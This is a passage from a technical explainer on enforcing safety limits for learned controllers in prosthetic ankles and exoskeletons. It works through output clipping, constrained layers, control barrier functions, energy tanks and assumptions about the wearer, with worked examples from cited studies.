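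Simulations suggest that this mismatch can matter a lot. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, trained a network to steer a wheeled robot past obstacles, with a final layer that enforced the limits. When they instead added the layer after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. Songyuan Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained a policy and a filter together on a simulated car. With the filter in the loop during the policy's training, the average reward was 19.2 and no run broke the limit. When the policy was trained without the filter in the loop, the reward fell to 9.0 and 1.6 per cent of runs broke the limit. This filter was also a neural network, and the researchers suspect that the untrained policy's many unsafe proposals made it harder to learn a good filter.

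In principle, a filter need not reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider a perfect filter, one that changes a command only if the command would take the system out of the viability kernel. They prove that the best policy trained and run with this filter achieves as much long-run reward as the best policy that is safe without one. The theorem concerns reinforcement learning, so it does not apply directly to an ankle policy that learned from recordings. Oh and colleagues also cite earlier reports of systems that oscillated because their policies, trained without the filter, kept proposing unsafe actions.

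Clipping the target also does not enforce a limit on the joint's angle, because the joint can pass 24 degrees while its target stays below that. A filter that limits the joint's angle has to predict where the joint is going.

The conditional constraint causes a different problem. It forbids commands between 1 and 3 degrees while the thigh is in a certain range, so replacing a forbidden output with the nearest permitted value turns 1.99 into 1 but 2.01 into 3. With the illustrative PD controller, a 2-degree jump in the target changes the foot's acceleration by 200 degrees per second squared, as much as the wearer's push in the earlier examples. If sensor noise moves the output back and forth across 2, the command can jump between 1 and 3 a hundred times a second.

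Giving the filter a memory stops the chatter. It can hold the command at 1 until the raw output rises to 3, then hold it at 3 until the output falls back to 1. Each crossing still needs one jump, but noise no longer triggers repeated jumps.

One filter can also break the limit that another enforces. Suppose a rate limiter with $\Delta = 1.5$ comes after this filter. When the filter switches from 1 to 3, the limiter sends 2.5, which is inside the forbidden band. Reversing the order lets the 2-degree jump through, which breaks the rate bound. The engineer has to apply both limits in one step by choosing the nearest command that satisfies both. If the previous command was 1, the command must then stay at or below 1 until the thigh leaves its range.

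### Limits built into the output layer

A designer can make the clip part of the network, so that training takes it into account. With the ReLU function $R$, the clip is

$$y_{\text{safe}} = -14 + R(y + 14) - R(y - 24),$$

which is just two more units and another weighted sum. A verifier can then treat the clipped policy as an ordinary ReLU network.

However, training through a clip can leave errors uncorrected. Suppose the recorded angle is 20 degrees and the raw output is 30. The clipped output is 24, which is wrong by 4 degrees, but a small change to the weights leaves it at 24, so that sample contributes nothing to the weight update. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) describes the same problem in layers that project an output onto the nearest permitted point.

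A smooth bounded layer avoids the completely flat part. For the ankle it could be

$$y = 5 + 19\tanh z ,$$

where $z$ is the last layer's weighted sum. The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so the command lies between −14 and 24 for any weights. The training signal still weakens near the limits. At $z = 3$ the command is 23.9 degrees, and it responds to changes in $z$ about a hundredth as strongly as it does at $z = 0$.

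Schneider and Kuhn propose a layer that shrinks the raw output towards a fixed point inside the permitted set. In one dimension, with that point at 5 degrees, it is

$$y = 5 + r\,(\text{clip}(u) - 5),$$

where $u$ is the raw output and the factor $r$ rises towards 1 as $u$ moves away from 5. With one suitable choice, $r = (d^2 + 100)/(d^2 + 200)$ for a distance $d$ from 5, a raw output of 30 gives 21.7 degrees and one of 60 gives 23.4. The two stay distinct, so training can still tell them apart. But the layer also turns a harmless 14 into 10.8, so nobody should add it to a network that has already been trained.

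For several outputs, *Pinet* (2025) uses a layer that moves the raw output to the nearest point of a convex set that can change with the input. Zhao and colleagues handle any number of linear limits that depend on the input. Their layer calculates candidate outputs on the boundaries of the limits, discards any that break another limit, and picks the one nearest the raw output. The ankle's global and rate bounds would give only four candidates: −14, 24, $p - \Delta$ and $p + \Delta$. With $m$ limits and many outputs, there can be as many as $2^m - 1$.

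The table compares these layers with ShardNet, the network described earlier that has a choice of permitted sets. Each guarantee covers every input that has a permitted output.

| Layer | Limits it can enforce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded layer with tanh | A fixed range for each output | Weak training signal near the limits |
| *Pinet* | A convex set, which can vary with the input | A projection to compute at every step |
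| Schneider and Kuhn | A convex set | The output never quite reaches the limit |
| Zhao and colleagues | Linear limits, which can vary with the input | Many candidates to check; the output can jump |
| ShardNet | Several separate permitted sets | The output can jump |

The extra computation varies widely. On a test with five outputs, Zhao and colleagues' layer took 1.3 seconds to process 1,000 inputs on a graphics processor, while a conventional solver took 26 seconds. A plain network took about a thousandth of a second but broke the equality constraints on every input, so its speed was of little use. An ankle controller with one output would need far less computation.

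### Mapping outputs to safe accelerations

Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, built joint limits into the meaning of the network's output. At each step, their method calculates the range of accelerations that keep a joint within its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes). The network outputs a number $m$ between −1 and 1, which the method maps onto that range:

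$$a = a_{\min} + \frac{1 + m}{2}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min}) .$$

For the ankle at 18 degrees, the exact bounds given earlier allow accelerations from −1,000 to 1,000 degrees per second squared at a speed of 90 degrees per second. An output of 0 then means no acceleration. At 100 degrees per second, the range is −1,000 to 0, and the same output means braking at 500 degrees per second squared. Every output is safe, so clipping is unnecessary. However, the network has to learn with the mapping in place, because the effect of an output depends on the joint's state.

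To find $a_{\max}$, the method assumes that the joint will brake as hard as its limits allow after the current step. It then computes the acceleration for the current step that would bring the joint to rest at its position limit. This resembles Del Prete's calculation but adds the jerk limit, which makes it harder because the joint needs time to build up its deceleration.

Kiemel and Kröger compared the mapping with penalties in the reward, using a simulated seven-joint arm that had to keep all its joints moving as fast as possible. Hard penalties cut the reward to zero when a joint exceeded a limit, while soft penalties began to reduce it at half the limit. They generated 1,000 trajectories with each trained network. Speeds are given as fractions of the maximum.

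| Method | Trajectories with a violation, at 240 / 20 commands a second | Average speed, at 240 / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping to safe accelerations | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.88 |
| Soft penalties | 8.0% / 1.2% | 0.51 / 0.44 |
| Hard penalties | 52.7% / 41.5% | 0.71 / 0.58 |

The mapping was safer and faster than the soft penalties. The task favours it, because the best trajectories run up to the limits and the penalties discourage going near them. A gentler penalty might have reduced speed less, but it still would not have guaranteed that the controller stayed within the limits.

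Calculating the range took 111 microseconds per joint on a desktop processor. At 100 commands a second, that is about 1 per cent of the time available, so even a much slower processor in a prosthesis could probably do it in time. The guarantee covers the planned motion and assumes that the joint follows it. It does not account for a person pushing on the joint.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a more general tool for turning a limit on the state into a limit on the command. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. For every safe state, some available command must satisfy

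$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h ,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin $h$ may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't shrink at all. If the controller always obeys the inequality, a system that starts safe stays safe. The barrier certificate described earlier proves something about one particular policy, whereas a control barrier function leaves the policy open and says which commands are acceptable.

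For the ankle's upper limit, the obvious margin is $h = 24 - q$, so $\dot h = -v$. With $\gamma = 10$ per second, the inequality becomes

$$v \le 10\,(24 - q) .$$

At 18 degrees, the joint may approach the limit at up to 60 degrees per second. This restricts the speed, but the motor controls the acceleration $u$. The remedy is to treat the speed condition as a new margin, $b = 10(24 - q) - v$, and apply the same rule again. Since $\dot b = -10v - u$, requiring $\dot b \ge -10b$ gives

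$$u \le 100\,(24 - q) - 20\,v .$$

Suppose the joint is at 18 degrees, moving at 40 degrees per second, and the policy commands a target of 24 degrees. The illustrative PD controller would accelerate the joint at $100 \times 6 - 10 \times 40 = 200$ degrees per second squared, but the barrier allows at most $100 \times 6 - 20 \times 40 = -200$. The filter therefore has to lower the target to 20 degrees, which makes the PD controller's acceleration $-200$. A fixed clip at 24 degrees would have left the command unchanged.

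When a robot has several joints or limits, the barrier filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the policy's that satisfies all the inequalities. With one joint and one limit, it clips the policy's command to a limit that changes with the state, by taking the smaller of the two.

The guarantee fails if the motor can't brake as hard as the filter requires. At the highest speed allowed by the speed condition, the joint has to decelerate at $\gamma^2$ times its distance from the limit. With $\gamma = 10$ and 10 degrees left, that is 1,000 degrees per second squared, the maximum for the ankle in these examples. With the ankle's full 38-degree range left, the filter could require 3,800. A $\gamma$ of about 5 or less would keep the required braking within the maximum across the whole range, but the filter would start slowing the joint sooner.

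Songyuan Zhang and colleagues simulated a point that had to stay within a range two units wide and could accelerate by at most one unit. By the same arithmetic, $\gamma$ should be no more than about 0.7. A barrier that didn't account for the acceleration limit kept the point in range in 99.95 per cent of runs from safe starting states with $\gamma = 0.5$, and in none with $\gamma = 3$.

The braking condition provides a better margin for a single joint:

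$$b = \sqrt{2a\,(24 - q)} - v .$$

A filter based on this barrier never requires more than the available deceleration $a$ while $b$ is zero or positive. In the example at 18 degrees and 40 degrees per second, with $\gamma = 10$, it would allow an acceleration of up to 330, so the policy's original command would pass. In simulation, Songyuan Zhang and colleagues found no violations with a barrier of this kind, and the policy earned more reward than with the cautious $\gamma = 0.5$.

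### Barriers for a controller that acts in steps

These inequalities assume that the controller acts continuously. Cao and Tang give a version for one that acts in steps. It predicts the joint's next angle $q^+$ from the proposed torque, a model of the robot and an estimate of outside forces, then requires

$$24 - q^+ \ge (1 - \alpha)(24 - q), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1 .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance. If the joint starts in range, a theorem guarantees that it will be in range at every later sample under two conditions. The prediction must be right, or its error must be within a margin built into the limits, and some permitted torque must satisfy the inequality at every step. The theorem covers the time between samples only if the margin is also wide enough to allow for movement during that time.

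Ensuring that a permitted torque exists is harder than it looks. At 18 degrees and 100 degrees per second, with steps of 10 milliseconds, the ankle could safely coast for one more step before braking. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the inequality allows an acceleration of up to 40,000 degrees per second squared, which is effectively no restriction, and the joint may soon be unable to stop in time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it requires a deceleration of 8,000, which is impossible. Zanolli and Del Prete rejected barrier functions because of this kind of conflict. Cao and Tang state that they assume feasibility, and their experiments tested a softer method of avoiding joint limits, without this guarantee.

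### A barrier on an exoskeleton

Gurriet, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Variable Assistance for Lower Body Exoskeletons*, used a barrier on people wearing an earlier version of the Atalante exoskeleton. They wanted users who were recovering movement to do some of the work themselves. Their virtual guide filter lets the hip and knee of the swinging leg move freely within a tube around a planned walk and pushes back near the edge. An assistance factor $\Xi$ sets the tube's half-width in degrees:

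$$0.5 + 7\,(1 - \Xi) .$$

At $\Xi = 0.5$, each joint may stray 4 degrees to either side.

The filter repeatedly simulates what would happen if a backup PD controller took over, because it has no formula for the states from which the joint can stay in the tube. Each time, it runs two simulations, one for each direction in which the user could push as hard as possible. Two are enough because, in the single-joint model, a weaker push always leads to a result between these extremes. To set the size of the push, Gurriet and colleagues measured how much torque people could produce.

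The smallest margin found in the simulations determines how much of the backup torque the filter applies. It applies none at a margin of 1, in the middle of the tube, about an eighth at 0.5, and all of it at zero, apart from a damping term. Blending the torque in gradually is easier on the wearer than waiting until the last moment to act.

Eight able-bodied people walked with the filter at $\Xi = 0.5$. Gurriet and colleagues show the joint angles for one of them. That person's joint angles stayed within the tube both when they tried to follow the planned walk and when they let the exoskeleton do the work. But as assistance decreased, an operator standing behind the exoskeleton had to help keep it stable. The filter enforced limits on individual joints, which did not ensure that the whole device stayed upright. It also acted only on the swinging leg, where the user's push comes mainly from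 muscles, whereas a prosthetic ankle also has to carry body weight.

### Limiting kinetic energy

A limit can also cover the motion of a whole robot at once. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, capped a robot arm's kinetic energy $K$, because the energy a robot can transfer in a collision is closely related to the risk of injury. Their margin is $h = K_{\max} - K$. If the robot already compensates for gravity, the barrier condition is

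$$P \le \gamma\,(K_{\max} - K) ,$$

where $P$ is the mechanical power that the controller puts into the arm. The filter needs no knowledge of the controller, so it can sit behind a neural network as easily as behind a conventional program. Califano and colleagues prove that its correction only ever takes energy out of the arm. A passive controller therefore stays passive, which was not always true of the joint-limit method tested on the Franka arm described earlier.

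In one test on a real arm, a sudden change of target produced 2.3 joules of kinetic energy without the filter, but the filter kept the energy below the limit of 1 joule. In another test, the researchers released an arm that was pulling on a string. The energy briefly exceeded the limit at the highest setting of $\gamma$, probably because the motors could not change their torque quickly enough.

The result most relevant to worn devices is how far a person's push can raise the arm's energy above the limit. If the push adds a power $P_{\text{ext}}$ that the filter does not measure, and the energy settles at a constant level, that level exceeds the limit by $P_{\text{ext}}/\gamma$. An unmeasured 5 watts would add 0.1 joules with $\gamma = 50$ and 0.5 joules with $\gamma = 10$. A low $\gamma$ therefore makes the limit weaker against a push, even though it slows the arm earlier when nobody touches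 the robot. When someone pushed the real arm by hand, including an estimate of the push in the filter brought the energy close to the limit, though still briefly above it.

A prosthesis would need a different energy limit. The wearer's own leg swings the device forward at every step, and a cap on the device's total kinetic energy could brake that swing.

### When no safe command exists

A filter that looks for the nearest safe command can't return one if none exists. This happens when the ankle is at 18 degrees and moving at 120 degrees per second, because even full braking lets it reach 25.2 degrees. The program still has to send a command, so it should handle the resulting error from the optimisation routine.

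Cao and Tang let the filter relax the limit by an amount $s$, with a heavy penalty on $s$, so that it returns a torque that slightly violates the limit instead of failing. They recommend recording $s$ at every step. Engineers can then see how often the filter had to relax the limit, because $s$ is zero when it did not.

In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a separate learned fallback policy takes control when the filter finds no action it can certify. *FAITH* needs no such switch. Its filter is a network trained to stay close to the policy's command while avoiding predicted harm, with a heavy weight on harm. When every command leads to a violation, the filter's output approaches the command with the smallest predicted peak violation. For the simulated point, this meant braking immediately.

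Songyuan Zhang and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid robot pushed towards a protected area. It learned to fall away from the area when it could not keep its balance, and it stayed out in 85 per cent of runs, against 22 per cent without a filter. They state that the method has no formal guarantee. A prosthesis could not use this solution, because the wearer would fall. Full braking at the ankle may minimise the excess angle but still be the wrong choice for someone in mid-stride. Before using a filter that minimises harm, a designer has to decide how to weigh a degree of excess ankle angle against a fall.

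### Software, firmware and mechanical stops

No single layer has to enforce every limit. A filter beside the policy has access to the most information, such as the thigh's position, so it is the natural place for conditional constraints and prediction. But it may share a processor and sensors with the policy, so a program crash or a wrong angle reading can make both fail at once.

The motor controller runs its own program, called firmware, which can cap current and torque, stop the motor when the joint passes a fixed angle, and detect when commands stop arriving. It usually runs faster than the policy and keeps working if the policy's processor fails. Its limits should be simple enough to test thoroughly, because they have to hold when every layer above them has failed. Mechanical stops work even without power, but the impact can be violent.

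Each limit should be set far enough inside the next to allow for overshoot. In *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions*, Barjini, Bahari and Mattila (2026) set the software limits on a large industrial arm a fixed distance inside its mechanical ones. They then tightened the barrier conditions by the largest measured difference between the joints' commanded and actual speeds. The same approach would suit the ankle. If its mechanical stops were at 26 degrees, a software limit of 24 degrees would leave enough room for the peak of 25.6 degrees in the earlier overshoot example, but not for the peak of 28.2 degrees when the foot was already moving fast.

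### Filtering compared with weight repair

Majd and colleagues compared NNRepLayer with three other ways of correcting a network, but not with a clip or a rate limiter. The comparison below therefore combines results from different systems.

| | Clip or rate limiter | Filter based on the state | Weight repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every input and every network | States and pushes that the model allows for | The repair samples, or a whole region if a verifier proves it |
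| Commands that were already permitted | Unchanged | Unchanged if they lead to safe states | May change, and a few may become violations |
| Typical side effect | Delay, or a jump if the permitted set has a gap | Early braking or oscillation | Less accurate commands elsewhere |
| Work at each step | A few comparisons | From about 0.1 milliseconds per joint to a full optimisation | None |
| Work in advance | Almost none | A model of the device and bounds on the push | Minutes to hours of solving |
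| After retraining the network | Still valid | Still valid | Needs repeating |

Filtering clearly provides better coverage than repair for limits on the command. It is also faster for the ankle, where a few comparisons take almost no time and repair can take all night. The case for repair is stronger when a filter would have to act often. A policy that regularly outputs 30 degrees and is limited to 24 is not working as its designer intended, and one that regularly relies on a rate limiter will move late. Repair changes the weights, which can correct these problems across many related inputs, while a filter corrects each command separately.

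For the conditional constraint, repair can reduce how often the policy's output enters the forbidden band, and a filter with memory can correct the outputs that still do. The filter provides the guarantee, so the repair need not be perfect. When a good simulator is available, training the policy with the filter in place may achieve the same thing more directly.

Repairing the forty-input network would not be enough to enforce a limit on the ankle's angle, because the network does not receive that angle. A filter can read the angle from the device's sensor and act on it without any change to the policy. An engineer using such a filter should also count how often it intervenes, because a rising count may be an early sign that the policy no longer suits the wearer.

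## The person as part of the system being verified

A filter that keeps the ankle's angle in range has to predict how the joint will move next, and much of that movement depends on the wearer. Engineers can model a motor accurately from measurements, but they can't do this for a person about to trip on a kerb. Every proof about the closed loop therefore relies on an assumption about the wearer, such as a limit on how hard they push or a range for their joint stiffness. This assumption is easy to overlook when it is part of the model.

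Writing the proof as a contract makes the assumption visible. If A is the set of things the user may do, and B is the set of limits the device must keep, the contract is:

*If the device starts in a permitted state and the user stays within A, the device stays within B.*

In the earlier braking example, A limits the wearer's push to 200 degrees per second squared, and B limits the joint to 24 degrees. If the push reaches 201, the joint may still stay in range, but the proof no longer applies. Widening A covers more situations, but the joint then has to move more slowly near its limits.

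### A model with uncertain human stiffness

He, Thomas and Sentis (2019), in *Robust Estimator-Based Safety Verification*, worked out such a contract for a simplified exoskeleton with one joint. Their model consists of a mass, a damper and a spring. The mass and damper represent the exoskeleton, and the spring represents the person, who pushes back harder the further the exoskeleton moves from the limb's resting position. The contact force is $y = k(x_e - x_h)$, where $x_e$ is the exoskeleton's position, $x_h$ is the resting position and $k$ is the person's stiffness. If the motor applies a force $u$, the model with their numbers is

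$$\ddot y + 12\,\dot y + k\,y = k\,u .$$

The numbers have no units. Under A, $k$ lies between 4 and 12. B requires the motor force to stay within 1.2 in either direction and the contact force to change at a rate of at most 12.

A backup controller, $u = -1.2y$, makes the contact force die away for any stiffness in the range. The motor force may not exceed 1.2, so under this controller the contact force must stay within 1. The force could still break a limit before it dies away, so He and colleagues search for an invariant set of forces and rates of change. A program finds ellipses that the system never leaves under the backup controller, whether the stiffness $k$ is 4 or 12. Because the stiffness enters the equations linearly, these two checks cover every value in between.

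The device measures only the two forces, so it must estimate the rest of the state. It makes one estimate for $k = 4$ and another for $k = 12$, then uses the less safe of the two. It also adds an allowance for error in the initial estimate, which shrinks as $e^{-0.68t}$ and takes about seven seconds to fall to a hundredth of its first value. When the estimated state nears the edge of the invariant set, the backup controller takes over.

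In one simulation, with a true stiffness of 8, the ordinary controller's target contact force swung between −1.2 and 1.2. The backup controller kept the system inside the safe set, although control switched rapidly between the two near the edge. The simulation had no sensor noise. With noise, the allowance for error would never shrink to zero.

### Stumbles, spasms and adaptation

The resting position $x_h$ is missing from the equation above because the model keeps it still. The simulated person resists the exoskeleton but never moves. If the person moves the limb at a steady speed $s$, the contact force settles at

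$$y = u - 12s .$$

The motor force can be at most 1.2, so at any speed above $2.2/12$, or about 0.18, no permitted command keeps the contact force within 1. This limit does not depend on the stiffness $k$, so a wider range for $k$ would not help. A stumble is a fast, unplanned movement, so it breaks an assumption that the stiffness range does not cover.

A spasm can break the contract even while the stiffness $k$ stays in its allowed range, because the proof treats $k$ as unknown but constant. Suppose the contact force is 0.5 and $k$ is 4, so the exoskeleton is 0.125 from the resting position. If the muscles tighten and $k$ jumps to 12 before anything moves, the force rises to 1.5, which is 50 per cent over its limit, even though both values of $k$ are allowed. The assumption A would also have to limit how fast the stiffness can change.

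Adaptation is slower and harder to notice. A range measured in the first week may be wrong by the tenth, once the wearer has got used to the device. Even a single session may not produce one reliable number. Zhou, Paik and Atashzar (2023), in *Upper-limb Geometric MyoPassivity Map for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, measured how much energy a person's arm absorbs when a robot shakes the hand. Five healthy people held a handle that moved in eight directions, once or three times a second, while they either relaxed or tensed their forearm muscles to 40 per cent of maximum. The measure was

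$$\xi = \frac{\int f v\,dt}{\int v^2\,dt},$$

where $f$ is the reaction force and $v$ is the hand's speed. Every participant's arm absorbed more by this measure at the lower frequency, in every direction. Tensing the muscles raised $\xi$ in nearly all directions and sometimes doubled it. A value measured on a relaxed arm could therefore be wrong by a factor of two a moment later.

A device with a force sensor can check part of A while it runs. It could estimate the wearer's push and switch to a fallback when the push exceeds the assumed maximum. By then the wearer has already violated A, and the original proof does not show that the fallback will work from that state, so the designer needs a second contract for the fallback, with a wider A and probably a weaker B.

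### Harm within the limits

A device can also harm its user even when both sides of the contract hold. The gait trainer whose user broke a shinbone was apparently working as intended. The timing of a powered joint's torque can determine whether it helps or hinders the user.

Suppose the torque on the joint and the joint's speed both follow a cosine with one cycle per second, with amplitudes of 10 Nm and 2 radians per second:

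$$\tau = 10\cos(2\pi t), \qquad v = 2\cos(2\pi t) .$$

The power is the product of torque and angular velocity, $20\cos^2(2\pi t)$, which averages 10 watts, so the motor is helping the joint move. If the torque has the opposite sign, the motor absorbs an average of 10 watts, which the wearer has to supply. In both cases the angle swings 18 degrees either way, so if it is centred on 5 degrees, it stays between about −13 and 23 degrees, inside the ankle's range. The peak torque and its maximum rate of change are also the same in both cases, so limits on angle, torque and the torque's rate of change cannot distinguish them.

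A delay alone can switch the motor from delivering power to absorbing it. If the torque arrives a tenth of a second late, the motor still delivers 8.1 watts on average. With a delay of a quarter of a second the average is zero, and with half a second the motor absorbs the full 10 watts.

Someone walking downstairs needs the leg to brake, which means absorbing energy. Delivering energy can do harm. If the foot is already swinging towards a kerb, for example, extra power makes the impact harder. A rule that torque must never oppose the movement would therefore forbid useful braking and allow some dangerous pushes. The torque needs to suit the movement the wearer intends, and no sensor measures that intention directly.

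### Passivity

Passivity, which came up earlier with the Franka arm, limits energy instead of torque or angle: a device may not give out more than it has taken in or had stored. For a single joint, this means that at every time $t$,

$$\int_0^t \tau v\,ds \le E_0 ,$$

where $\tau$ is the torque on the wearer and $E_0$ is the energy stored at the start. With 2 joules stored, the helpful torque in the last example breaks this limit within a quarter of a second. The torque that opposes the movement satisfies it for ever. Passivity therefore forbids the assistance and permits the hindrance, so it cannot serve as a test of whether a device is helping.

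Passivity protects against self-reinforcing vibrations. A device that reacts slightly late to the wearer's movements can add energy to each swing, so that a small tremor grows until the torque reaches its limit. If the device and the person are both passive, the two together cannot keep generating energy in this way. Conversely, for any robot that is not passive, one can construct a passive environment that makes the combination unstable, as *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) explains.

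This is attractive for worn devices because A no longer needs a range of stiffness, only that the person be passive. According to Zhou and colleagues, researchers commonly assume this about the user's limb. The assumption is plausible for a relaxed arm, but muscles supply energy, and some people with spasticity have rhythmic contractions that a stretch can set off. A device that stretches the muscle on each cycle might keep the contractions going.

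Walking assistance needs a continuing supply of energy. In the hip exoskeleton trials described earlier, the higher torque limit allowed an average of 23.8 watts of helpful power, or about 7,100 joules over a five-minute walk. Califano and colleagues note that a purely passive design therefore cannot perform tasks such as periodic locomotion.

Their remedy is an energy tank, a running total, kept in software, of the energy the controller may still give out. The total falls when the controller helps the wearer and rises when it brakes. Once the total drops below a small threshold, the controller switches off its command unless the command would refill the tank. A supervising program can also add energy when the task requires it. The calculation works for any command, so it can be used with a neural network, and *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) applies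 it to learned policies.

How well the passivity guarantee protects the wearer depends on the size of the tank. A tank holding 7,100 joules would keep the device passive for the whole five-minute walk. But that is enough energy to lift a 70-kilogram person ten metres, and passivity alone does not prevent the device from releasing it all at once. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) warns that energy accumulated in a tank could later cause violent, unexpected motion. In its test of a tank-based controller, the stored energy allowed a change in stiffness to take effect instantly, and the robot moved fast. Besides passivity, a worn device would need limits on how much energy the tank can hold and how quickly the controller can use that energy.

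Changing the tank's mathematics does not avoid the problem of running out. One proposal uses an energy function that never reaches zero, so the tank is never formally empty. Califano and colleagues tried it on a one-kilogram mass pushed by a force of one newton, with one joule in the tank. After 1.4 seconds, when the mass had received the whole joule, the equations stopped having a solution.

### Learned torques with an energy tank

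Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, combined energy tanks with a learned controller on an exoskeleton for the arm. It works as follows:

1. Motion sensors on the wearer's arm measure its angles 200 times a second.
2. A simulated arm with 24 muscle-tendon units copies the movement. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning on 30 recorded motion sequences, decides how strongly to activate each muscle.
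3. The torques at the simulated joints become a first estimate of what the wearer's joints need.
4. An optimisation program smooths this estimate and keeps the torque and its rate of change within limits. It also uses a learned score that rises when the interaction between person and robot looks unusual.
5. A torque controller delivers a fraction of the result, and two energy tanks keep the device passive.

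The last two steps cover different risks. When a wearer suddenly reversed their arm movement to imitate a collision, the unusual-interaction score rose and the program cut the torque, while the tanks act only on the energy balance.

The proof of passivity requires suitable controller settings and a known bound on the error in the friction estimate. In a further theorem, Chen and colleagues prove that the delivered torque follows the desired torque as long as the tanks do not have to intervene. They assume that the wearer absorbs energy, writing that "dissipation can always be presumed in the environment". The environment here is a person with working muscles, and the assumption about that person corresponds to A in the contract.

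Five able-bodied people tried the system, which assisted two shoulder joints and the elbow. Compared with not wearing the exoskeleton, activity in the main muscle fell by 45 to 64 per cent when they held their arms still in three positions, and by 33 per cent when they bent the elbow. When they moved all three joints, activity in two muscles fell by 47 to 48 per cent.

The results for holding still do not show that a passive controller could assist walking. A motor supporting a motionless arm delivers no mechanical energy because the joint is not moving, so it does not drain the controller's energy tank, whereas providing 23.8 watts of walking assistance does.

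In one test, the elbow's tank started low. The exoskeleton compensated for its own weight and friction but gave no assistance until about 14 seconds in, when the wearer moved the joint in a way that refilled the tank. This suits a healthy volunteer, but someone with a weak arm may be unable to make the effort needed to restore assistance. Chen and colleagues list a guaranteed minimum level of assistance as future work.

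In the experiments, the cable-driven elbow also mildly hindered participants while staying within the limits. It turned slowly when they lowered their arms, so they instinctively pushed against it and their triceps worked harder. A joint that resists in this way absorbs energy, so requiring passivity would not prevent this resistance.

### Certifying changes in stiffness

The ankle's PD controller acts like a spring and a damper with fixed settings. Variable impedance control lets a policy change those settings during a movement, for example to make a joint stiff for push-off and soft for landing. Each setting may be stable alone, but changing between them can add energy. If a joint is 0.2 radians from its target and its stiffness rises from 20 to 60 Nm per radian, the energy in the virtual spring, $\tfrac12Kx^2$, rises from 0.4 to 1.2 joules, and the motor supplies the difference when the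 joint springs back. A policy that stiffened the joint far from its target and softened it near it would add energy on every swing.

Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, use a known condition that rules this out. In one dimension, with inertia $H$, damping $D$, stiffness $K$ and a positive constant $\alpha$, it is

$$D \ge \alpha H, \qquad \dot K + \alpha\dot D \le 2\alpha K .$$

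In their experiments $\alpha$ is 0.05, so with constant damping the stiffness may grow by at most 10 per cent a second. Instead of testing each candidate policy against the condition, they build it into the way the policy chooses its settings:

$$D = \alpha H + s_D^2, \qquad \dot K = 2\alpha K - \alpha\dot D - s_K^2 .$$

The learning algorithm may pick any values for $s_D$ and $s_K$. Squares are never negative, so every policy it tries meets the condition, including the poor ones early in training.

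A governor then keeps the torque within what the motors can produce. It multiplies both squares by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which preserves the condition. The torque has the form $\tau_0 + \beta\tau_1$, so the largest permitted $\beta$ is easy to find. If $\tau_0$ is 25 Nm, $\tau_1$ is 30 Nm and the limit is 40 Nm, the largest permitted $\beta$ is 0.5. Clipping the torque would also keep it within the limit, but the joint would no longer behave like the certified spring and damper. The governor can't keep the torque within the limit if $\tau_0$ alone exceeds it.

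Kumar and Prakash trained a robot arm in simulation to hand an object to a seated person while avoiding an obstacle. When they removed the stability condition for the second half of the movement, the training score still improved, but the arm oscillated and its stiffness grew without limit. They tested the governor on the real arm with the torque limits halved. The motors reached their limits in three of five movements without the governor and in none with it.

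The stability condition is difficult to apply to a worn device because it is for a robot moving freely, with nothing pushing on it. Kumar and Prakash say that this prevents its direct use in tasks with a lot of contact, and a prosthesis is always in contact with its user. They also prove that the tracking error stays bounded under a bounded disturbance, but the proof needs such a large safety margin that $K + \alpha D$ has to fall throughout the movement. With $\alpha = 0.05$, damping would have to drop by more than 20 newton-seconds per metre for each extra newton per metre of stiffness, and it started at only 30. The theorem therefore does not, in practice, cover a stiffness that rises near a target, as it did in the experiment.

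### A dead zone for uncertain muscle signals

A policy can also incorrectly estimate what the wearer is trying to do. In *General Performance Guarantee for Human Torque Estimation-Based Task-Agnostic Assistive Exoskeleton Control*, Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026) studied an arm exoskeleton that estimates the wearer's torque from electromyography (EMG), a recording of the muscles' electrical activity. They call assistance "matched" if it acts in the same direction as the wearer's torque and is no larger.

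To make matched assistance more likely, their controller ignores small estimates and reduces large ones. If the estimated torque is $\hat\tau$ and the threshold is $T$, the robot's torque is

$$\tau_r = \begin{cases} \hat\tau - \operatorname{sign}(\hat\tau)\,T & \text{if } |\hat\tau| \ge T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the wearer produces 6 Nm, the estimate is 9 Nm and the threshold is 4 Nm. The robot adds 9 − 4 = 5 Nm, which is matched despite the 3 Nm error. Assistance is always matched if the error is no larger than the threshold.

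The guarantee comes from choosing $T = 2L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the estimator's average absolute error. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the probability of matched assistance is at least 0.89. The assumption about the distribution matters a lot:

| Assumption about the errors | Guaranteed probability with $T = 2L$ |
|---|---|
| Normal, centred on zero | 0.89 |
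| Normal, with any centre | 0.78 |
| Any distribution | 0.50 |

The last row follows from Markov's inequality, which says that errors can exceed twice their average at most half the time.

The bound $L$ holds with high probability if the training samples are independent and come from the same distribution as future data. Successive muscle readings are not independent, and Hoang and colleagues trained the estimator on a single task, following a random trajectory. They say the guarantee extends to tasks outside the training data, but this follows from the mathematics only if those tasks produce the same distribution of signals and torques.

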